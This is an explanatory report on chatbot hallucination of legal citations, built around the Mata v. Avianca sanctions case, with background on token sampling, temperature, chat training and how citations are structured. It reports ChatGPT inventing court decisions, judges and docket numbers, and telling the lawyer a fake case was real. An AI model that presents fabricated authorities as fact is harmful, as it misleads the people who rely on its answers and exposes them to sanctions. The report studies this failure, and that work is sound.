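# Why chatbots name the wrong judges, courts and companies, and why readers believe them

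## How a chatbot writes an answer and what a legal citation contains

On March 1, 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca over an injured knee filed a brief in federal court in Manhattan that cited several decisions in airline cases that did not exist. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had produced the decisions, including case names, volumes and page numbers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers and their firm for filing the decisions and then standing by them. Understanding how this happened requires some background on how a language model produces text and how American lawyers cite cases.

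### One token at a time

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes the text so far and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which only four words can follow "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The chatbot picks one of these words at random, weighted by their probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this process until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

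A chatbot also answers questions by predicting one token at a time. Given a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and a cue that an answer comes next, a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" is in the text, to "Darwin". The model's own earlier output is part of the text, just as the user's words are, so if an early token in the answer is wrong, the model picks later tokens to fit it.

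A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the likeliest token. The model first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each candidate, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the formula gives the four numbers above. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the program takes the most likely word every time, so the same prompt should always give the same answer, though in practice some variation can persist.

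A high temperature may well contribute to invented cases, but it can't be the only cause. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put questions about American court decisions to four language models, mostly at temperature zero, and still got false answers. The formula suggests why. The probabilities sum to one whatever the scores are, so some token is always the most likely. Suppose a model has to continue "760 F.3d" with a page number and has learned nothing that strongly favors one page over another. The probability is spread over hundreds of numbers, and the program prints one of them anyway. Lowering the temperature to zero only makes it print the same one each time. The reader sees the page number but not how low its probability was.

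The scores come from training. In the first stage, the developer runs the model over a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and at each position compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that word, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the penalty. The model learns facts as well as grammar this way. After training on enough sentences that name Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*, it gives her name a high probability after the words "*A Room of One's Own* was written by". A model that has been trained only to predict text in this way is called a base model.

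Training leaves the developer with a set of weights, which contain no table of court decisions for the model to consult. The model may still give a famous citation correctly, because the citation appeared in the training text often enough to make the right digits the likely ones. But the model produces correct and invented citations through the same loop, and no step in that loop looks anything up. Retrieval adds a lookup before the answer begins. Software searches a database or the web and puts the results into the text that the model continues. The model still writes the answer token by token and can depart from what the search found.

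### From base model to chatbot

A base model makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with five more questions, as many web pages do. Developers fix this with chat training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two stages. Instruction tuning continues the same next-word training on a collection of questions and commands, each paired with a suitable response. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. People have usually marked one response as accepted and the other as rejected, and the model is trained to produce the accepted one. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the prompt asks for help with embezzling money, and the accepted response declines.

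Developers also silently add a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's message. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and calls for "thorough responses to complex and open-ended questions".

After this training, a model is likely to continue a question with an answer, and a request for supporting cases with a tidy list of cases and a sentence or two on each. In *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them into citing*, an Associated Press report on the Avianca hearing, Neumeister (2023) described ChatGPT's output as "essay-like answers". Chat training can also make a model more likely to decline or to output "I don't know", but, as with any other continuation, it does so only when it gives those words enough probability.

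According to Neumeister, the attorney for Steven Schwartz's firm told the judge that Schwartz, the lawyer who researched the Avianca brief, "thought he was dealing with a standard search engine". A search engine matches the user's words against an index of existing pages and returns links to them. The pages may be wrong or irrelevant, but they exist, and when nothing matches, the search engine returns no links. A chatbot without retrieval composes new text for each prompt instead of searching an index. It has no equivalent of an empty results list, and it can write just as fluently when there is nothing to find.

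### One citation taken apart

A case citation works like a street address. Here is a real one:

*Campbell v. Air Jamaica Ltd.*, 760 F.3d 1165 (11th Cir. 2014)

Gonzaga University's *Case Citation Elements* lists the parts of a citation as the case name, the volume, the reporter and its series, the first page, the court and the date. A reporter is a set of volumes that collects court decisions. The volume, series and page together make up the reporter citation. The citation 760 F.3d 1165 refers to a decision that starts on page 1165 of volume 760 of the Federal Reporter, third series. The Eleventh Circuit (2015) used the same reporter citation for that decision in a later airline case.

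Marcus (2014) wrote the opinion at that address, *Allan Campbell v. Air Jamaica Ltd*. Campbell began the case pro se, meaning without a lawyer. His flight from Kingston to Fort Lauderdale was late, the airline moved him to the next day's flight and charged him $150 for the change, and he sued under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. The appeals court let him pursue only the $150. The opinion's first page also lists the docket number (the court's own file number), the judges who heard the appeal, and the judge who wrote for them, none of which are in the citation.

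| Part | In *Campbell* | How far the other parts fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Allan Campbell; Air Jamaica and Caribbean Airlines | Not at all |
| Volume | 760 | Roughly, from the year |
| Reporter and series | F.3d | Almost fully, from the court and year |
| First page | 1165 | Not at all |
| Court | Eleventh Circuit | F.3d narrows it to the federal courts of appeals |
| Year | 2014 | Roughly, from the volume |
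| Docket number | 12-14860 | Only the opening "12", and that loosely |
| Panel | Marcus, Coogler, Bowen | Hardly at all |
| Author | Marcus | Normally someone on the panel |

Some of these parts can be worked out from others. In 1932 the publisher West began putting the opinions of district courts (the federal trial courts) into a separate series, the Federal Supplement. That left the Federal Reporter to the courts of appeals, according to Drake University's law library. So a case cited to "F.3d", the Federal Reporter's third series, was decided by a federal court of appeals, with few exceptions, and a case cited to "F. Supp. 3d" by a trial court. Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), for instance, is at 678 F. Supp. 3d 443.

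The volume number also rises with the year. The third series ran from 1993 to 2021 and filled 999 volumes, about 36 a year, which puts 2014 around volume 750. *Campbell*, decided that year, is in volume 760. A person or program that had learned this pattern could produce a volume and year that look right together without knowing any cases.

The page number follows no such pattern. OpenJurist's *3 F.4th*, a contents list for one volume of the current fourth series, shows the first opinions starting on pages 1, 10, 24, 32, 45 and 61. Each starting page depends on the length of the earlier opinions, so a writer has to know that *Campbell* starts on page 1165 and can't work it out. The docket number is nearly as arbitrary. Its first two digits give the year the court opened the file, and the rest is a serial number.

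Knowing which court decided a case isn't enough to work out which judges heard it. Two of the three judges who heard *Campbell*, L. Scott Coogler of Alabama and Dudley H. Bowen Jr. of Georgia, were trial judges visiting the Eleventh Circuit, as footnotes on the opinion's first page show. A complete list of the Eleventh Circuit's own judges would not include them. An outsider's name on a panel is therefore a reason to check, but not proof of an error.

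OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar distinction for text in general. Spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, so models stop getting them wrong as they grow, but nobody can predict an arbitrary and rarely mentioned fact from patterns alone. If that's right, a model's bad citations should have the correct format, a plausible court and a volume that fits the year, but the wrong pages, docket numbers and judges.

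### Three kinds of error

Such mistakes are usually called hallucinations. In this report, a hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI's definition is nearly the same, "plausible but false statements generated by language models", but there is no agreed definition. Dahl and colleagues distinguish output that conflicts with the prompt, output that has no basis in the training text, and output that conflicts with the facts of the world. They measure only the third kind, because that is the kind a lawyer cannot tolerate, and this report's definition follows theirs.

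Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented details without intending to deceive. They object that hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model perceives nothing when it produces text. They have a point, but courts, researchers and AI companies mostly use "hallucination".

Readers need a different check to catch each of three errors in legal answers. All three occur in the material ChatGPT produced for the lawyers in the Avianca case.

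A fabricated citation refers to a case that does not exist. The brief cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit. The clerk of that court confirmed to Castel that the decision was not authentic, and that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. Looking up the citation exposes this kind of error, because it leads to a different case or to none.

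Misattribution attaches something real to a matter it has no connection with, and a fabricated citation can contain several misattributions. The text of "Varghese", a case that never took place, named Patrick Higginbotham as one of the three judges. He is a real judge, but of the Fifth Circuit. The docket number was also real, but belonged to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. Searching for each detail separately would turn up a real judge and a real docket number, so the reader has to check whether they belong together.

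A misrepresented case is real and correctly cited, but it doesn't support the point it is cited for. The discussion in "Varghese" of how a bankruptcy suspends other lawsuits cites *In re Rimstat*, 212 F.3d 1039 (7th Cir. 2000). *Rimstat* is about sanctions for attorney misconduct under Rule 11, the same rule that Castel applied to the lawyers, and doesn't discuss that suspension. If retrieval has put the full opinion into the prompt, misrepresenting it is also a conflict with the prompt under Dahl and colleagues' scheme.

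*Campbell* shows how hard this last kind of error can be to notice. Part of the opinion concerns the Montreal Convention's two-year deadline for suing. Campbell filed his first complaint in time, in September 2011, and an amended one in December, after the deadline had passed. Marcus held that the amended complaint counted as filed on the date of the original. He distinguished this from tolling, which suspends the deadline itself, and noted that courts had refused to apply local tolling rules to claims under the Convention. A brief that cited *Campbell* as authority for tolling would have the parties, volume, page, court and year correct but the law backwards. To catch the error, someone would have to read past the twentieth page of the opinion.

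## What ChatGPT invented in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata's lawyers needed a case in which something had suspended the Montreal Convention's deadline, and *Campbell* would have been no help to them.

Mata was on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York on August 27, 2019, when, by his account, an employee hit his left knee with a metal serving cart. The Convention gives a passenger two years from arrival to sue, so his deadline was August 28, 2021. He first sued in July 2020, but Avianca had filed for bankruptcy that May, which triggered an automatic stay halting lawsuits against it. After Avianca emerged from bankruptcy, the two sides agreed to drop the first suit, and Mata filed a new one on February 2, 2022, about five months after the deadline. In January 2023 Avianca asked Castel to dismiss the new suit as too late.

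Peter LoDuca signed the brief opposing dismissal, which his colleague Schwartz had written. LoDuca's *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023) makes two main arguments. The first is that state courts can hear claims under the Convention, so New York's three-year limit for negligence should apply. The second is that the bankruptcy stay paused the two-year limit.

Castel rejected both when he dismissed Mata's claim on June 22, 2023. He wrote that a state court may hear a claim under the Convention, but the Convention's time limit still applies, not the state's. On tolling, he followed the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. It had treated the two-year limit in the older Warsaw Convention, whose wording is nearly identical, as a condition of having a claim, so the period can't be paused. He also relied on *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), in which the U.S. District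 Court for the Eastern District of New York rejected the same bankruptcy argument, made against American Airlines by a passenger on a flight to Jamaica.

A real decision, *Ireland*, had addressed Mata's exact question, and it went against his position. A lawyer searching a legal database for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the Montreal deadline would probably have found *Ireland* or nothing.

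### The prompts

Schwartz's firm worked mostly in New York's state courts, and its account with the research service Fastcase gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used. He later gave the court a record of his prompts, and Castel (2023) quoted the main ones in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

The first prompt began "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" and mentioned the Montreal Convention. ChatGPT produced a general account of the Convention, time limits and the bankruptcy stay. Its response included the claim that the answer depends on the law of the country where the passenger sues, although, as Castel noted, courts have generally read the Convention as intended to set a uniform limit. The response concluded that bankruptcy does toll the deadline, but it contained no case law.

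Schwartz then asked ChatGPT to "provide case law in support" and to "show me specific holdings in federal cases" where an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. He also asked it to "show me more cases" and to "give me some cases" where the Convention had allowed such a pause. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

In all of these prompts, Schwartz assumed the answer instead of asking whether any court had allowed tolling. His leading questions may well have contributed to the inventions, but this is a single conversation with nothing to compare it to, and a neutral request for cases on the subject might have produced fakes too. ChatGPT gave the wrong legal conclusion first and invented the cases only when Schwartz asked for support.

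At this stage Schwartz had only summaries and excerpts, which he quoted from in the brief. The court received the longer "opinions" in April, after Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies. *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a prompt asking ChatGPT to show the court's opinion in "Varghese", and ChatGPT's response began "Certainly!"

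In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, the programmer Willison (2023) points out a down arrow from ChatGPT's interface in five of the filed copies, which were scans of screenshots. On May 27, 2023, he tried to reproduce the "Varghese" opinion by asking ChatGPT 3.5 for a complete summary of the case. ChatGPT sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes apologized that it could find no information. The difficulty of reproducing the opinion made him wonder whether someone had deliberately produced the longer texts to cover up the first mistake. His test can't settle that, because ChatGPT may have changed between the spring and late May.

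### The Varghese opinion

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was the main case cited for the tolling argument. The invented opinion looks most convincing at the top, where it has a panel of judges, a docket number and a reporter citation.

The fake *Varghese* opinion lists Adalberto Jordan as its author and Robin Rosenbaum and Patrick Higginbotham as the other two judges. Jordan and Rosenbaum sit on the Eleventh Circuit. Higginbotham is a Fifth Circuit judge, but he could have been visiting, like two of the judges in *Campbell*. The clerk's failure to find any party named Varghese was much stronger evidence that the case was fake.

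The docket number belongs to *Cornea*. The reporter citation, 925 F.3d 1339, falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, which starts on page 1291 and was decided in 2019 by a different court, the D.C. Circuit. Courts number their cases in sequence, and a reporter has some decision on nearly every page, so almost any plausible number will match a real case. These matches therefore don't show that ChatGPT had learned anything about either case.

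Castel called the invented opinion's legal analysis "gibberish", and its story soon contradicts itself. At first, Susan Varghese is suing over the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese. Then the plaintiff is Anish Varghese, who complains that China Southern overbooked his flight from Bangkok to New York, with a layover in Guangzhou, and refused to let him board. Arbitration comes up abruptly. Anish files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a debtor's assets are sold to pay creditors, as a tactical response to losing in the trial court. Later, with no explanation, he is in Chapter 13, in which a person keeps property and repays debts over several years. The airline is also bankrupt, in China. Quotation marks open and never close, and the text stops without a conclusion.

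The plaintiff's bankruptcies are also irrelevant, because the automatic stay protects a debtor from being sued, and Mata's argument depended on the airline being the debtor. The passage that LoDuca quoted in the brief has none of this confusion. It addresses tolling directly and reads like a competent, rather bland appellate opinion.

Castel listed twelve authorities that "Varghese" cites. Six don't exist as cited. The other six are real cases with correct names and reporter citations, but they lack the quoted language or don't support the point they are cited for. *Begier v. I.R.S.*, for example, is about whether a bankruptcy trustee can recover certain payments that the debtor made to the tax authorities. *Kaiser Steel v. W. S. Ranch* does involve a stay, but of a federal case while New Mexico's courts settled a question about the state constitution. Someone skimming for the word "stay"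 could miss the difference.

Two of the six nonexistent citations use the names of real cases. The real *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a 1996 Supreme Court decision on what damages relatives can recover after a death, is at 516 U.S. 217. "Varghese" cites "Zicherman" as a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision at 516 F.3d 1237. Similarly, the real *In re BDC 56 LLC* is at 330 F.3d 111, and the invented one is at 330 B.R. 466, in a reporter for bankruptcy cases. In both pairs, the volume number is the same, but the reporter, page, court and year are different. One matching volume number could be chance, but two suggest that ChatGPT partly reproduced the real citations and added new details to fit the wrong reporter.

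The invented "Zicherman", which "Varghese" relies on, also has its own facts. In the passage that LoDuca quoted, Korean Air files for bankruptcy on December 23, 1998, the bankruptcy court lifts the stay on December 10, 2001, and the passengers sue a week later. The passage then has the Eleventh Circuit say "we have held" that a stay can toll the Warsaw Convention's limit. It cites two decisions for this, from the Second and Fifth Circuits, so "we" is wrong whether or not the cases exist. ChatGPT also invented the Second Circuit decision, *Miller v. United Airlines*.

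### Miller and Petersen

"Miller" is only two paragraphs long and breaks off at the words "Section 11 of the Bankruptcy Act of 1898". It mixes real things with false ones more closely than "Varghese" does. "Miller" applies the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on international flights, to a claim from the crash of United Airlines Flight 585. That crash did happen, in 1991, but the flight was domestic, from Denver to Colorado Springs.

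In "Miller", United files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy (reorganization) on December 4, 1992. Castel found no public record of any United bankruptcy around that time. The airline did file in December 2002, so the invented filing has the right company and month but is a decade early. One of the defendant's attorneys is Alberto R. Gonzales, supposedly of the firm Curtis, Mallet-Prevost, Colt & Mosle. Castel pointed out that this is the name of the U.S. Attorney General from 2005 to 2007.

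The cited docket number belongs to *Vitale v. First Fidelity*, which three other Second Circuit judges heard. The cited page is in *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, a Third Circuit decision.

"Petersen v. Iran Air" is supposedly a 2012 decision by Judge Reggie Walton of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Its three reference numbers lead to three different cases, none of them before Walton. The docket number leads to a suit before Judge Ellen Huvelle. The Federal Supplement citation leads to an opinion by Judge Beryl Howell. The number for Lexis, a commercial database, leads to a case in Michigan.

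The text of "Petersen v. Iran Air" confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state, referring to "the state courts of Washington". It also cites its own page 126 as authority for the claim that the court shares jurisdiction with other courts.

The outcome also seems to have changed between the two filings. In the March brief, which spells the name "Peterson", the plaintiff wins the point because state courts share jurisdiction and filing "in state court in Washington" was enough. In the opinion LoDuca filed in April, the plaintiff's argument that Washington's state courts have concurrent jurisdiction is "unavailing". If Schwartz had compared the opinion with his brief, he would have seen that the case apparently worked against his client.

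Castel noted only that the other three opinions had similar deficiencies. They are "Shaboon v. Egyptair", "Martinez v. Delta Airlines" and "Estate of Durden v. KLM", supposedly from state appeals courts in Illinois, Texas and Georgia. According to the brief, the passengers in both "Martinez" and "Durden" were flying from Amsterdam to Atlanta, and both courts had jurisdiction partly because the airline had a presence in the state. Mata's lawyers cited all three, like "Petersen", to show that state courts can hear these claims. That doesn't change the two-year limit, so the cases wouldn't have saved Mata's suit even if they had been real.

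### The errors by kind

The table sorts the errors that Castel documented. Some could go in more than one row. "Zicherman", for example, is a real name on an invented decision. It counts here as fabricated because no such decision exists at that citation.

| Kind | What ChatGPT produced | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | "Varghese", "Miller", "Petersen", "Shaboon", "Martinez", "Durden" | No such decisions; the lawyers acknowledged that ChatGPT generated them |
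| Fabricated | "Holliday", "Gen. Wire Spring", "Hyatt", "Zaunbrecher", all cited in "Varghese" | Other cases at all four citations |
| Fabricated | "Zicherman" (11th Cir. 2008); "In re BDC 56" (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | Real cases with these names, from other courts and years, that don't discuss the bankruptcy stay |
| Misattributed | Jordan, Parker and Walton as authors | Real judges, but the opinions don't exist |
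| Misattributed | Higginbotham on an Eleventh Circuit panel | A Fifth Circuit judge |
| Misattributed | Docket numbers 18-13694, 98-7926 and 10-0542 | *Cornea*, *Vitale* and *Cummins-Allison v. Kappos* |
| Misattributed | Flight 585 in a Warsaw Convention case | A domestic flight |
| Misattributed | A United bankruptcy in 1992 | No public record of one; United filed in 2002 |
| Misattributed | Alberto R. Gonzales as an airline's attorney | The name of a former U.S. Attorney General |
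| Misattributed | "State courts of Washington" in a D.C. case | The District of Columbia confused with Washington state |
| Misattributed | *In re PPI Enterprises* as a Second Circuit case | A Third Circuit case |
| Misrepresented | *Rimstat*, *PPI Enterprises*, *Begier* and *Kaiser Steel* on the bankruptcy stay | None of them discusses it |
| Misrepresented | *El Al v. Tseng*, quoted on the purpose of the Montreal Convention | The quotation isn't in the opinion |
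| Misrepresented | *In re Gandy* as support in "Varghese" | Upheld a refusal to send a dispute to arbitration |

The brief itself also misrepresented real cases, as the fake opinions had. Castel found that of the brief's real cases, only *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* and, in part, *Doe v. United States* supported the points LoDuca cited them for. Both concern the general standard for dismissing a lawsuit, so no real case supported the brief's arguments on the Montreal Convention or bankruptcy.

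The invented citations also give a rough idea of which parts of a citation a model gets right. In *Order to Show Cause*, Castel (2023) noted in May that several of them lead to real Eleventh Circuit cases from the stated year. Across his two orders, he traced nine invented federal reporter citations to real cases. He gives the real case's year for eight, and it matches the invented year in all eight. The court matches in five of the nine, and the case name in none.

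This is roughly what one would expect if volume and year follow a pattern that a model can learn and page numbers don't. But the citation for "Holliday", 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984), matches *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* in every part, and the one for "Petersen" matches *United States v. ISS Marine Services* in the same way. ChatGPT may have reproduced two real citations with the wrong names attached. The matches could also be chance. If a new opinion starts every dozen pages or so, about one of nine random page numbers should be a first page. Two matches are too few to tell, and Castel chose his examples only to show that the cases were fake.

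### Whether the airlines existed

Some press reports described the errors differently. Neumeister, reporting on the June hearing, wrote that several of the cases "weren't real or involved airlines that didn't exist". After the sanctions, Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, repeated this and added that some cases "misidentified judges".

The addition about judges is correct, but the sanctions order doesn't support the claim about airlines. The six fake opinions have China Southern, EgyptAir, Iran Air, Delta, KLM and United in their titles, and "Zicherman" has Korean Air. All of these are real carriers. The closest to an exception is "Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines", supposedly decided in 1996. North Central was a real airline, but it had disappeared in a merger in 1979.

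Neumeister names no imaginary airline, and the simplest reading is that he garbled the point. One could conceivably appear elsewhere in ChatGPT's output, since Castel described only three of the six opinions in detail. ChatGPT put real airlines into lawsuits that never happened and put United into a bankruptcy that never happened. It may have invented a bankruptcy for China Southern too. View from the Wing's *Lawyer Faces Sanctions After Suing Airline, Filing ChatGPT-Written Brief* says the airline has never filed for bankruptcy, but View from the Wing is a travel blog, and Castel didn't address the question.

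Looking up whether the airline exists would not have caught any of the six fakes, because they all named real airlines. The fakes could also harm those airlines. Castel listed damage to the reputation of "a party attributed with fictional conduct" among the harms of fake opinions.

### How the fakes came out

In a five-page reply on March 15, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cited cases, and that the few they did find didn't support the points at issue. They listed seven missing "decisions" and put quotation marks around each to set it apart from a real case. Willison shows from the filings that they had searched for "Varghese" by name and by citation, and had found nothing like the quoted passages in any other case.

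Castel's court ran its own search and couldn't find several of the cases either. On April 11 and 12 Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies. In an affidavit of April 25, LoDuca provided excerpts, which he described as "what is made available by online database", and admitted that he couldn't locate "Zicherman". The next day Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find "Varghese" or "Miller" on Westlaw, a commercial database. They had also looked up the two docket numbers in PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, and got different cases.

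The lawyers took another month to admit where the opinions came from. Schwartz had tried and failed to find "Varghese" himself, but he assumed ChatGPT had access to sources he didn't. ChatGPT had also told him the case was real. On May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he shouldn't be sanctioned, Schwartz acknowledged that the cases came from ChatGPT.

Even then, the lawyers whom Schwartz and his firm hired for the sanctions proceedings listed three of the invented cases among the authorities in the first version of their brief to Castel. They soon caught the mistake themselves and corrected it.

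Castel found that Schwartz and LoDuca had both acted in bad faith, based more on their own conduct than on ChatGPT's errors. LoDuca had sworn to filings without reading any of the cases and, to get Schwartz more time, had falsely told the court that he was on vacation. Schwartz had kept quiet about failing to find "Varghese". Castel wrote that "the record now would look quite different" if they had owned up after Avianca's reply or the April orders.

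Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. CBS News' *Lawyers fined for filing bogus case law created by ChatGPT* reported "$5,000 fines on two lawyers and a law firm", which sounds like three separate fines. Avianca hadn't asked for its legal fees, and Castel didn't award any. He considered whether the fake opinions might break the law against forging a judge's signature or a court's seal, and concluded that they didn't, because the opinions had neither.

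He also gave the lawyers and their firm fourteen days to send letters to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of one of the six opinions. The letters to the judges had to include the sanctions order, the transcript of the June hearing and the fake opinion in that judge's name. Castel didn't require an apology, writing that "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology." The letter about "Varghese" had to go to Jordan. The order didn't require one to Higginbotham, whom ChatGPT had put on the wrong court but hadn't named as the author.

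## The view that chatbots continue text without regard to truth

The simplest explanation of the Avianca citations is that ChatGPT continued Schwartz's prompts with likely text, as it does when it gives a correct answer. No step depended on whether the cases existed. On this view a hallucination isn't a malfunction, and the only way to tell a false answer from a true one is to check it against the facts.

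### Form and meaning

The argument is older than ChatGPT. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a set of pairs, $M \subseteq E \times I$, where $E$ contains expressions and $I$ contains the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. Understanding an expression is recovering the intent behind it. Training text supplies only the expressions, so on this argument more text doesn't help.

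In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. The octopus finally fails when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks.

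Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Later chatbots handle such requests far better, so the example is dated, though the argument may still hold. To the suggestion that enough text might solve the problem, Bender and Koller replied that people constantly come up with new things to say, and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many responses.

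This argument doesn't by itself explain the Avianca citations, for two reasons. First, it covers systems trained only to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from data that carries more than form, and the human judgments used in chat training are arguably such data. Second, as they point out, meaning isn't the same as truth, since people who mean what they say can be mistaken.

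The second gap is especially wide for citations. *Campbell*'s location at 760 F.3d 1165 is a fact about which strings of text go together. An octopus that had listened to enough lawyers could get the citation right without knowing what an airline is. So a lack of meaning can't be the whole reason ChatGPT got its citations wrong. ChatGPT is still in the octopus's position, though, with access to the cable but not to the islands.

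### Parrots and bullshit

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this view a lasting name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. A stochastic parrot works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, based on how likely they are to combine and without reference to meaning. Readers find the result coherent because they are used to treating fluent text as someone's attempt to communicate.

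In one example, Bender, Gebru and colleagues illustrate coherence with a passage about Dmitry Utkin of the Wagner mercenary group, written by GPT-3, a later OpenAI model. It gives him a birth year, a home in Moscow, a seat in the Russian parliament since 2016 and a string of military commands with dates. The paper doesn't say which of these details are true. But the passage already shows the tendency to supply specific details wherever the genre calls for them, which caused trouble in *Mata*.

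They link the risks of such text to how it can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it." In *Mata*, Castel had to assign accountability afterwards, to the lawyers and their firm. Bender still argues publicly against these systems. Bender's *Media* lists a March 2026 op-ed, written with Alex Hanna, on why ChatGPT seems intelligent but isn't really.

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, called ChatGPT's output bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. For Frankfurt, a liar has to pay attention to the truth because he misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, while a bullshitter doesn't pay attention to it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about "his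 enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it trivially doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, which is to produce text that passes for a person's. They are more tentative about whether it produces hard bullshit, because that depends on disputed views about whether a program can intend anything.

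The three philosophers themselves raise the objection that a rock doesn't intend to convey truths either, yet nobody calls it a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces sentences that look like assertions.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" cites the Avianca brief as an example and argues against calling the error a "hallucination" or a "confabulation". Both words suggest that something special happens only when the output is false, whereas ChatGPT goes through the same process when it is right.

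### Filling in a citation

The fake citation *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) shows how the process would work. Suppose the text so far is a request for federal cases in which an airline's bankruptcy paused the deadline for suing, followed by the start of a list. The table goes through the citation in order, then adds the judge named as author in the longer opinion. It treats each item as a single draw, although a name or number can take several tokens. The probabilities are illustrative, not measurements of ChatGPT.

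| Slot | Item drawn | What the earlier text favors | Illustrative probability of this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Varghese | A surname, out of many thousands | 0.1% |
| Airline | China Southern | A carrier, because the request is about airlines | 1% |
| Volume | 925 | A number below 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Reporter | F.3d | A federal reporter, because the request is for federal cases | 80% |
| Page | 1339 | A number up to about 1,400 | 0.1% |
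| Court | 11th Cir. | A court of appeals, because of "F.3d" | 15% |
| Year | 2019 | A year close to the one that volume 925 implies | 60% |
| Author | Jordan | A judge whose name often appears near "Eleventh Circuit" | 10% |

The model fills each slot with the right type of item because the training text is so regular about types. In a passenger's lawsuit, a company nearly always follows "v.", and a number practically always follows "F.3d". The model can therefore be almost certain to produce a page number while having very little basis for choosing a particular one. It still produces one despite the low figures in the last column, because something always has to come next.

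The probability of the whole citation is the product of the steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $x_i$ is the item in slot $i$. Each factor is the probability of the next item given the text before it, not the probability that the case exists.

The same formula can give a correct citation. After "*Campbell v. Air Jamaica Ltd.*, 760 F.3d", a model might give the page number 1165 a probability of 95% if its training text included that citation often enough. But *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* never existed, so no text had paired that name with a volume or page. The model would fill in the rest of the citation with what is usual in airline cases. Those items fit the genre and mostly fit each other, but they don't all belong to one real lawsuit.

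A model that is usually right about each item in a citation could still often get the citation wrong. Suppose a user names the plaintiff in a real case, and the model supplies the airline, volume, page, court, year and author. If each of the six is 90% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all six are right is $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$. At 99% per item, it is 94%.

The items in a real citation aren't independent, so 53% isn't a real estimate of how often all six are right. With the same 90% accuracy per item, that chance could be as high as 90%, if the errors always fall in the same answers, or as low as 40%, if no answer contains more than one. The errors seem more likely to cluster. A model that has learned *Campbell* well enough to get the arbitrary page number right will probably get the court and the year right too. And once a model has written a wrong volume number,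 it tends to pick a year that matches it.

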